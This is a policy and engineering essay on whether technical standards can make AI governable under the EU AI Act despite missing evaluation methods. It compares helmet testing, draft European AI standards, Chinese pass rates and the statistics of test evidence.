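# Can engineering standards make AI governable without accepted evaluation methods?

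## What a standard does and what AI evaluation lacks

An engineering standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, test methods or vocabulary for repeated use. Standards fix the thread of a screw and the shape of a plug. Legislators lean on them because a statute cannot hold that much technical detail, and because a written requirement with a written test lets someone other than the manufacturer check the product. The European Union has taken this route with artificial intelligence. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, lays general duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It leaves standards bodies to spell out what meeting those duties involves. (A provider is the organisation that puts a system on the market; a deployer is the organisation that uses it.)

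Standards normally depend on tests that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results, and few such tests exist for AI. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, concede that AI "lacks universally accepted methods for many aspects of evaluation and assurance". They nonetheless conclude that standards can supply "a framework that makes behaviour governable" if those standards combine risk management with repeatable checks and structured safety arguments. Both claims may be true, but it is not obvious how to reconcile them.

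### How a standard works: the bicycle helmet

The European Union's law on protective equipment, *Regulation (EU) 2016/425 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires gear that guards against impacts to be "sufficiently shock-absorbent to prevent injury". No laboratory could test that phrase as it stands, and two inspectors could easily read it differently. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) provides a test in *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), a draft revision of the European helmet standard. A laboratory fits the helmet to an artificial head and drops it so that it hits a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second, the speed of a fall from about one and a half metres. The helmet fails if the measured peak acceleration exceeds 250 g (250 times the acceleration of gravity). The laboratory also tests helmets that it has heated, chilled and artificially aged, and drops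 some onto an anvil shaped like a kerbstone.

The vague duty now has a test method and a threshold, but it also needs an assessor. In Europe this is often a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state to check products, and makers of protective equipment must name the one they used. The American regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), lets manufacturers certify their own helmets. According to CPSC's *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance*, they must test at least eight helmets of each size, label every helmet they sell as compliant and provide their test records within 48 hours of a request. The American drop is faster than the European one, at 6.2 metres per second, and the limit is higher, at 300 g. The two authorities measure much the same thing but set different thresholds, so the choice of threshold is partly a decision about how much protection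 to demand.

Helmets that fail safety requirements can be recalled or withdrawn from sale. CPSC's *ProRider Recalls Bicycle Helmets Due to Risk of Serious Injury or Death* (2026) covers about 9,546 helmets that failed to meet the impact requirement and other requirements. A notice from Bromley Council in London lists batches of mountain-bike helmets that came off the market because the part holding the chinstrap could break, in breach of the European regulation.

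In the CEN draft, what the committee could require depended on what a laboratory could measure. The committee knew of no recognised method for measuring how well a helmet ventilates, so it set no ventilation requirement and only urged manufacturers to let air flow over the head. But the draft adds a limit on head rotation in an oblique crash and refers to a companion standard for the test.

### Kinds of requirement

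The 250 g limit is a product requirement, because it concerns how the helmet behaves. The American duty to keep test records is a process requirement, because it concerns what the manufacturer does, and an inspector checks it by reading files. Process requirements are attractive where tests are missing, because a committee can oblige a company to keep a risk file and investigate accidents without knowing how to measure the risk. However, a company can keep an excellent risk file and still make a bad product.

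*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the individuals whom a system might harm. The Commission likewise judged ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, a poor fit for the Act's quality-management requirement and requested a new standard.

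Standards also differ in breadth. A horizontal standard applies to AI systems in general, and a sectoral standard to one field of use, such as medicine or road transport. Bisconti and Galisai explain why a horizontal standard cannot set every threshold: a rate of missed cases that would be acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. A horizontal standard can require both providers to measure their missed cases, but the tolerable rate must be set elsewhere. The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants them instead to require each provider to demonstrate that the measures and thresholds it chose are appropriate.

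### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

In the European procedure, the law sets essential requirements, and the Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write standards that support them. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, data, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC, for AI standards in ten areas.

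JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the standard. Its experts join through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. In the text, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a document containing only recommendations cannot support the legal effect that comes later. An annex, usually Annex Z, pairs each clause of the standard with the legal provision it serves, and consultants appointed by the Commission examine the pairing. The national standards bodies put the draft out for enquiry and then vote on it.

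After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation gives the document the legal effect of a harmonised standard, called presumption of conformity: the law presumes that a system built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The current helmet standard, CEN's *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2012), was cited under the present regulation in March 2018. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators postponed the high-risk duties, giving late AI standards as one reason. The duties now apply from December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as biometrics, and from August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

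The Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, but the Commission's 2023 request left out the duties specific to providers of these models. Those providers can rely on a code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity.

What the presumption settles is who has to prove what. A provider that follows a cited standard can point to it, and the authorities must show that the system falls short. A provider that goes its own way has to defend its own method. The limits are considerable, though:

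- Under the EU AI Act's *Article 40*, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A gap in the standard is a gap in the presumption.
- Authorities can rebut it. Article 79 of the EU AI Act obliges a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, to evaluate a system against all the Act's requirements once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk.
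- Compliance is not a complete defence. Under *Article 82*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, an authority that finds a compliant high-risk system dangerous must still require the operator to remove the danger.

The presumption is also a legal status, not a physical property of the product. According to the British government's *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), goods that follow harmonised European standards and enter Great Britain on the basis of the European CE mark get no presumption under Britain's own product rules. The same helmet can therefore have the presumption in Calais but not in Dover. Citing a standard in the Official Journal also does not improve the test it contains if the committee chose a poor one.

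### What makes an evaluation method acceptable

A test suitable for a standard needs validity, reproducibility and an acceptance threshold.

A test is valid to the extent that it measures the property people use it to judge. The helmet test uses peak acceleration as a proxy for head injury, and the new limit on rotation suggests that this proxy was incomplete. AI tests often use weaker proxies. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of ROUGE, a common score for machine-written summaries. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference text, so a false summary can score well. Bisconti and Galisai similarly criticize benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers compare models, because many reward matching surface patterns over an ability that carries over to new cases.

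Reproducibility is the degree to which different laboratories get the same result from the same test. Many AI models produce their outputs partly at random, so a model can give different answers to the same question. A laboratory can suppress this variation by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the software versions, but the system that customers use may run under different conditions. El Filali and Bedar report that even the spacing of the input text, or the handling of the marker that opens it, can shift a score substantially.

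A test may be reproducible without being valid. In one common way of scoring multiple-choice questions, the evaluator compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answers A, B, C and D instead of having it write an answer. The result is easy to reproduce, but El Filali and Bedar warn that it can overstate the ability of a model that happens to suit the question format.

The acceptance threshold is the value at which a system passes or fails. Measurement alone cannot supply it. For example, measuring a hiring tool's error rates for men and women does not determine how large a difference should make the tool fail. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *Role of Standards* (2024) that technical bodies hesitate to settle such questions of value and may not be equipped to. It concluded that if a standard provides a way to measure risk but sets no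 limit, compliance does not show that the risk is acceptable.

AI tests differ in what they lack. Since 2002 the US standards institute NIST has measured the accuracy of commercial face recognition, a task in which each comparison has a right answer, though measuring the error rate does not settle how many errors a police force should tolerate. Tests of systems that write or act freely commonly fall short on validity and thresholds, and often on reproducibility. Legislators have demanded evaluation anyway. The AI Act, as El Filali and Bedar note, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but gives little indication of which protocols those are.

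### Four difficulties

AI evaluation lacks, first of all, accepted test methods. To probe a chatbot for bias or manipulation, testers need many scenarios and people who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and it is hard to specify this work so that two laboratories reach similar findings. The helmet committee could leave ventilation out, but the AI committee has less freedom because Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for every essential requirement, whether or not a test exists. Where there is no test, the drafters can omit the point and lose the presumption of conformity for it, or write a process requirement instead.

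AI models also change quickly. Providers update them, sometimes by training them further on users' feedback, and the data a system receives in use drift away from the data its developers tested it on. A test report describes one version at one time. Repeating every test after every update could cost more than a provider can afford, so someone has to decide which changes require a new assessment.

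The same model can do well in one setting and badly in another. Bisconti and Galisai note that small shifts in the data can cause large drops in performance. The problem is greater for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, because their behaviour also depends on which tools they have and on the state of the computer when they start.

The last difficulty is that AI usually acts through people and organisations, whose influence a laboratory cannot observe by examining the model alone. The effects of a program that predicts equipment failure depend on how operators read its estimates, how managers reschedule maintenance, and whether repeated false alarms lead staff to ignore it. In a hospital, the patient's path through care and the rules on consent also matter.

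### What "governable" means

AI behaviour is governable, in the sense that matters here, if it is open to outside control. Four tests make that definite enough to apply to particular cases:

1. Someone can state the requirement precisely enough for a reader to recognise a breach. "No more than 250 g" qualifies; "sufficiently shock-absorbent" on its own does not.
2. Outsiders can check whether the system or its provider meets the requirement, and different outsiders reach the same answer.
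3. Departures become visible after release, through logs, monitoring, complaints or incident reports, to someone able to act on them.
4. An authority can compel correction, whether by ordering a change, withdrawing the system from the market or imposing a penalty.

The tests apply to process requirements as well as product requirements, so an AI system can be governable in one respect and not in another. For example, inspectors may agree on whether a risk file exists but disagree on whether the system is safe. On paper, the AI Act provides amply for the third and fourth tests. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* lists powers to monitor systems remotely, obtain data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. The lack of accepted evaluation methods bears most directly on the second test, but it can also affect the others. An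 authority may have all the legal powers it needs but no measurement that would justify using them, and a provider's logs may record a change in behaviour that no written requirement forbids.

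## What the AI standards written so far require

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas of the AI Act, but by late October 2026 it had cited only one in the Official Journal, EN 18286 on quality management. Most of the others are still drafts. The table below shows the status of the main documents and the kind of requirement each contains. The status entries come from *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality portal, and from later catalogue records such as *AI Risk Management* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. "EN" marks a European standard and "prEN" a draft of one.

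| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | Published 2023 | Process requirements |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for providers | Published; cited October 2026 | Process requirements |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; German enquiry ended 11 November 2026 | Process requirements; the provider sets the thresholds |
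| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; sent to enquiry 28 May 2026 | A required technical capability, plus process requirements |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft; German edition dated January 2027 | Requirements and guidance on transparency |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 | Requirements on oversight |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | German project opened 4 August 2026 | Requirements and guidance on accuracy |
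| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | In development, July 2026 | Test methods |

Process requirements came first, and the work on test methods is mostly unfinished.

### Management systems

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires the organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and report the results to its managers. ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor can check most of the requirements in ISO/IEC 42001 by reading documents and interviewing staff. The certificate covers the management system, not any particular model.

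The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management, because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation assesses against its own objectives. The Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI could reasonably begin with bad loans and fines under the ISO definition, but the Act requires it to begin with the applicants it might wrongly turn down.

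EN 18286 is the European replacement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up, running and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems, whatever their sector. Article 17 requires such a system to include, among other things, written procedures for design, data management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents. It also requires procedures for testing before, during and after development. An inspector can check whether a provider wrote a test procedure and followed it. It is harder to determine whether the procedure tests the right property, and a standard for every sector can do little to settle that.

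According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October. A provider that follows the standard can now claim the presumption of conformity for quality management, but not for accuracy, which Article 15 covers.

Legislators made quality management a legal duty, so somebody had to write a standard for it, and the drafters were not simply avoiding the hard part by doing so. The Commission reviews drafts against a checklist agreed with the standards bodies. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, tests should be reproducible, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company. A quality management standard fits the last criterion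 badly because it concerns the company by its nature.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) also accepts specifications based on technology, process or methodology. It calls for testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable".

### Risk management, from intended purpose to residual risk

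The draft most relevant to thresholds is prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A hypothetical company that sells recruiters a program for ranking job applications can illustrate its procedure.

Before analysing any risk, the company needs a policy for deciding which risks it will accept. It then sets criteria for individual residual risks (those that remain after safeguards) and for the system's overall residual risk. It also needs competent staff, a plan and a risk management file to hold the records.

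The analysis begins with the intended purpose. Its definition covers promotional material and sales statements as well as the instructions for use, so the company cannot define the purpose narrowly in a technical annex and then advertise something broader. The company must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the draft defines to include unintentional misuse and interaction with other systems. For example, if the purpose is to help recruiters decide which applications to read first, a busy recruiter might reject everyone in the bottom half without reading their applications.

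The company next looks for hazards and traces how they could lead to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to it. Here the hazard could be a model that gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment. The hazardous situation arises when a woman returning from parental leave applies for a job through the program. The harm is that she loses a fair chance at the job. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, along with injury to health, which considerably extends product-safety practice.

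For each such chain, the company estimates probability and severity and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, the company works through a hierarchy of controls in the order given by Article 9 of the Act. It first reduces the risk through design where technically feasible, then adds safeguards against the remaining risk, and then informs and trains the people who use the system. In the example, the company might first retrain the model without employment dates, then add a warning that appears when the shortlist is unbalanced, and finally instruct recruiters to read low-ranked applications.

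The company has to verify that the controls work and judge each residual risk. It then judges the overall residual risk, since several tolerable risks may be intolerable together. Testing follows a written plan and can include trials in real conditions. After release, the company collects and reviews information from use and acts on it.

An inspector can check every step in this sequence, but the result depends on the criteria chosen at the start. The scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one maker of ranking software accepts a gap of two percentage points between the shares of men and women it shortlists, while a competitor accepts eight. Both criteria are measurable, and both companies could document their reasons. An inspector could fault either company for having no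 criterion or no evidence to support it, but the scope clause gives no figure for judging whether a gap of two or eight points is acceptable.

Two annexes are relevant to the choice. One discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and the other discusses objective evidence that might support a criterion. Both are informative, which in a standard means they contain guidance but no requirements.

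The draft also requires the provider to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This could work as an indirect threshold, because a company whose criterion was far laxer than accepted practice would have trouble defending it. But the draft defines the state of the art by consolidated findings and good practice, and a note adds that research still at an experimental stage need not count. The requirement is therefore weakest where evaluation is least developed. For example, there may be little accepted practice for evaluating a chatbot's tendency to manipulate its users.

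The definition of testing is also loose. It covers activities that help someone discover and evaluate the properties of a "test item", which can be a requirements document or a user guide as well as software. A provider can verify a control by inspection, testing, alternative calculation or document review. This flexibility helps a standard cover very different systems, but it also lets two providers report that they verified a control after doing quite different work.

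This approach has a precedent in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Its scope clause is almost the same as the AI draft's, with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". Medical regulators have worked with the standard for years, but they also have standards for particular kinds of device, some with numerical limits, and doctors who can judge what complication rate is acceptable given the benefit of treatment. Many of the uses that the AI Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, lack comparable product standards. The Commission's 2025 request allows the drafters to write specifications for particular sectors, but generally does not require them to.

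### Logging, and the separate standard on accuracy

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the logging part of prEN 18229, comes closer to a product requirement. An AI system "shall" be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, including changes in the accuracy of its predictions, its security status and the quality of its data. The logs must help the provider monitor the system after release and the deployer monitor its operation. They must also help identify substantial modifications, which are changes that the original assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose.

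Under the draft's fairly demanding definition of traceability, an authority or the provider should be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An inspector could test this on a real set of logs. The provider chooses the appropriate level of traceability, within certain conditions. For instance, where a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. But a log of falling accuracy is useful only if the provider has a sound way of measuring accuracy.

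Work on accuracy and robustness has fallen behind. An earlier list from Portail Qualité divided prEN 18229 into two parts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, but neither accuracy nor robustness appeared among the main projects. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* records a new project for Part 4, on accuracy alone, from 4 August 2026. Some documents still use the old titles. A separate DIN entry for Part 2 has accuracy and robustness in its title, but its abstract describes transparency, and the risk management draft still refers to Part 1 by its old, broader name.

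DIN's entry gives no reason for the split, but the sequence of events suggests one. The Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, and when the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their structure, their scope and the level of detail in their technical requirements. The split also let the logging text go out for enquiry in May 2026 without waiting for agreement on how to measure accuracy. This explanation is an inference, but it would fit the wider pattern of process requirements moving ahead of test methods.

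Even a finished accuracy standard may contain few thresholds. The Commission's request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than a statistical score. The drafters must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" accuracy metrics and levels, but they need to supply metrics and defined levels themselves for particular kinds of system only "where justified". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry for Part 4, likewise describes a document not specific to any sector.

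Other committees are working on the test methods themselves. Portail Qualité's July list includes European work on evaluating computer vision, and international work on evaluating language processing and on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems. It also includes the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI, with a planned part on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. All of these were still in development. But the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks has been published, so the field already has some test standards.

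### The European delay

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, before legislators had finished the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. That month the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards jointly with the international bodies ISO and IEC. Writing its own standards gave the European committee a better chance of reflecting the Act's concern with individuals, but it also meant more drafting.

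The committees missed the April deadline. On 23 June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with a version that matched the final Act and gave them until 31 August, about ten weeks. It described the subject as "technically complex and novel". *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that the committees missed this deadline too.

In October 2025 the standards bodies decided to speed up six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announces that a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, would finish them. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. The standards bodies aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

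The boards also allowed a draft to be published without the final formal vote if the public enquiry ended positively. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication. A real flaw that a critic identified during the enquiry could therefore remain in the published standard. If the Commission then cited that standard, providers would have the presumption of conformity while the committee worked on the correction. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary, and argued that the enquiry remained open to all national members and stakeholders.

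The European Parliament and Council responded in July 2026 with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Without this change, those duties would have applied from 2 August 2026 with no cited standard in place. The regulation's preamble also gives late guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay, so the committees are not solely responsible.

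The new timetable is tight. Germany's public enquiry on risk management ended only in November 2026, and its draft on transparency is dated January 2027, so the transparency standard at least will miss the standards bodies' own target. CEN's catalogue forecasts publication of the logging standard on 30 May 2027. Such forecasts often move, but this date is three months after the Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, unless the Commission extends it. It also leaves only about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the Commission needs part of that time to review and cite the text. For EN 18286, about three months passed between adoption and citation.

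Companies had already complained about a gap of this size. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) covers the interview study by Kilian and colleagues, who spoke to 23 organisations about the coming standards. Under the timetable at the time, providers would have had some six to eight months between the publication of the standards and the date of application, but they expected to need at least a year. The study also discusses the cost of buying standards and the use of explicit thresholds in them. Its sample is small, and companies have an interest in later deadlines, but their estimate is plausible for a provider that must build a quality system, collect new test data and perhaps redesign its logs.

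The Commission can write "common specifications" itself under Article 41 of the Act when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so at that stage, but that it might issue guidance to fill gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review.

### Testing the model: China and the United States

China has set numbers. In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued a technical document called TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it and took effect in November 2025, again with prescribed question banks and pass rates. Providers of public chatbots and similar services use these rules for the security assessment that they submit when registering with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet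 regulator. The main figures in TC260-003 are these:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, inspected by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, inspected by keyword or classifier | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions that probe for prohibited content | 1,000 questions, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
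| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

The requirements in the last two rows work together, which is a more careful design than a single safety score. A provider could pass a refusal test by making the model refuse everything, so the rules also limit how often it may refuse legitimate questions.

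An official can use these figures to recognise a breach at once. For example, a service that gives 880 acceptable answers to 1,000 questions fails. A pass is harder to interpret because the provider compiles its own question bank, within the rules on size and coverage, and may carry out the assessment itself. The difference between one company's 93 per cent and another's 96 per cent may reflect easier questions or more lenient judges.

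The overall average can also hide a weakness in particular categories. The bank must cover 31 kinds of risk, and the 17 that concern "core socialist values" or discrimination each need at least 50 questions. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains exactly 50 on gender discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that failed every one would lose 2.5 percentage points. It could fail completely on four categories of that size and still score 90 per cent if it answered everything else acceptably.

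A high score on the Chinese test is evidence that a service avoids the content the authorities have prohibited. That content includes incitement to violence and ethnic hatred, which many governments would also want to prevent, but also content that harms the image of the state, so a foreign reader might regard part of the score as evidence of censorship. The precision of the 90 per cent figure does not settle that disagreement. The Chinese standard turns the state's value choice into a number, whereas the European risk management draft leaves the number to the provider.

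The American institute NIST has focused on how to conduct a test. In January 2026 it published a draft of AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which offers voluntary guidance for people who run benchmarks. The draft covers choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results, but it sets no pass rate.

Guidance of this kind addresses the weaknesses in the Chinese scores. If two evaluators explain what their benchmark is supposed to measure, record their settings and report the uncertainty in their results, a third evaluator can judge whether the scores are comparable. But the guidance covers only automated benchmarks, so it does little to help evaluate properties that only appear when people use a system over time.

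### Who decides what risk is acceptable

Legal scholars raised the problem of thresholds while the AI Act was still a proposal. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, argued that standards bodies, private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, questioned whether a system built for product safety is suited to protecting rights. Courts usually decide whether an interference with a right is justified by weighing its purpose and effects in the particular case, which a committee cannot do in advance for every employer and applicant.

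The risk management draft partly avoids this objection, because the committee leaves each provider to decide how much discrimination by recruitment software is acceptable. It also partly makes the objection worse, because someone who distrusts a committee of experts on this question has little reason to prefer a single company that has a commercial interest in the answer and no duty to consult the applicants.

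A market surveillance authority can reject the provider's judgement, and courts can interpret the Act regardless of what the standard contains. These powers offer real protection, but they apply after release and depend on the authority having enough evidence to challenge the provider's figure.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, took the dispute over the committee to the Ombudsman in July 2025 with a complaint about the Commission. The group argued that harmonised standards form part of EU law, as the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* in 2016, so their drafting should meet the law's standards of openness. It said that a few large companies dominated the work, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes of their meetings and the consultants' interests.

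The Commission replied in February 2026 that standardisation is a "private, independently operating activity", in which it may check procedure and legal fit but not interfere with technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. It considered a strong industry role reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also pointed out that the European Parliament and the member states can formally object to a standard after citation.

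The Commission answered the charge of domination by citing a questionnaire by the committee's own group on inclusiveness. The answers showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. An association for small businesses leads the working group for the standards on risk and quality management. CEN and CENELEC maintain that JTC 21 has drawn the widest participation yet in European AI standardisation.

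These facts are relevant, but they do not settle the complaint. A count of participants does not show who writes the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission itself acknowledged that consumer, environmental and labour groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process, despite EU grants. Outsiders also cannot check the count, because the membership list omits professional affiliations and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing them. The October 2025 shortcut also concentrates influence in a small drafting group, even when all its members come from the existing committee.

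A related complaint is about access to the texts. In 2024 the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards. The Commission holds that this covers a standard only once the Official Journal has cited it, because an uncited draft has no legal effect. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but the draft on risk management costs at least €173.40 in DIN's catalogue.

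The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully persuaded. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she noted that the Court had not decided whether agendas, minutes and lists of participants also had to be public. She called the issues significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and may affect fundamental rights.

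The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November, and her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration. Two days later, her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she still wanted the Commission to be more open about how those standards are developed.

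Publishing the minutes would help outsiders understand why the committee chose its wording, but it would not reveal the thresholds for acceptable risk, because each provider will set those later and can keep them in its own risk management file. Authorities can demand that file, but job or loan applicants will normally never see it. Article 15 of the Act requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which go to the organisation using the system. An employer could therefore learn how often a ranking program errs, but not how much discrimination its maker had decided to accept.

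## What tests can prove and how an engineering case is built around them

The European draft on risk management lets a provider choose its own limit for acceptable risk, but the provider still has to show that its system stays within it. The obvious way is to run the system on test cases and count the failures. How much the count proves depends on how many cases there were, how closely they resemble real use, and what the provider has changed since the test.

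For example, a hypothetical hospital triage assistant reads the notes a nurse takes when a patient arrives in the emergency department and recommends either immediate care or the waiting room. The most dangerous failure is sending someone who needs immediate care to the waiting room. To find out how often that happens, the provider runs the assistant on past records of patients who turned out to need immediate care.

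### How much a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant gives the right answer on all 1,000 records. An assistant that fails only rarely could manage this by luck, so the true failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such luck would occur only one time in twenty. Solving for it gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

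1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

After 1,000 clean cases the bound is 0.3 per cent, so the assistant might still miss up to three urgent patients in every thousand. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 clean cases, or about 47,000 cases in total if one goes wrong.

These are all urgent patients, and a doctor has to identify them. Confirming the right answer for 30,000 of them would take 2,500 hours at five minutes a record. Small groups of patients are even harder to cover. If only 50 of the 1,000 records belong to pregnant women, a perfect score on those 50 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8 per cent. The cases must also be independent, so 20 rewordings of one patient's notes do not count as 20 patients, although they may expose a weakness.

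Software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that new evidence revises. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000. Confidence in a much longer period has to come from somewhere other than the test. To believe after the same 1,000 hours that the program has an even chance of running another million without failing, an observer must more or less believe it before the test begins.

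### Easy patients and hard ones

All of this assumes that the test records resemble the patients the assistant will be used on. Suppose it misses 0.1 per cent of urgent patients with textbook symptoms and 5 per cent of those with unusual ones, such as a heart attack without chest pain. In a hospital where 10 per cent of urgent patients have unusual symptoms, it misses 0.59 per cent of urgent patients overall. In a hospital with many elderly patients, where that share is 40 per cent, the same software misses 2.06 per cent, more than three times the rate at the first hospital.

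A provider could help by reporting the two rates separately so that each hospital can work out its own figure. That works only if somebody knows in advance what makes a case hard. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much there is to know. It argues that robustness, which the AI Act requires, has no fixed meaning until the provider specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under which disturbances. For medical scans, the disturbances might include the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose. The list for a language-based triage tool would be quite different, with misspellings and missing notes near the top.

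### When two laboratories disagree

Suppose a standard allows the assistant at most 6 per cent wrong recommendations of any kind, and the true rate is 5 per cent. Two laboratories each draw 1,000 cases from the same population and follow the same procedure. Each expects about 50 errors, but about one laboratory in fifteen will find more than 60 by chance. So in about one pair of laboratories in eight, one will pass the assistant and the other will fail it, though neither has made a mistake.

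A more cautious rule makes laboratories disagree more often when each uses only 1,000 cases. If the standard requires 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 6 per cent, a laboratory can accept no more than 47 errors in 1,000 cases. The same assistant then passes only a little over a third of the time, and two laboratories testing it disagree nearly half the time. With 10,000 cases each, they would almost always agree under either rule. But when the true rate is exactly at the limit, two laboratories using the simpler rule disagree about half the time, however many cases they use.

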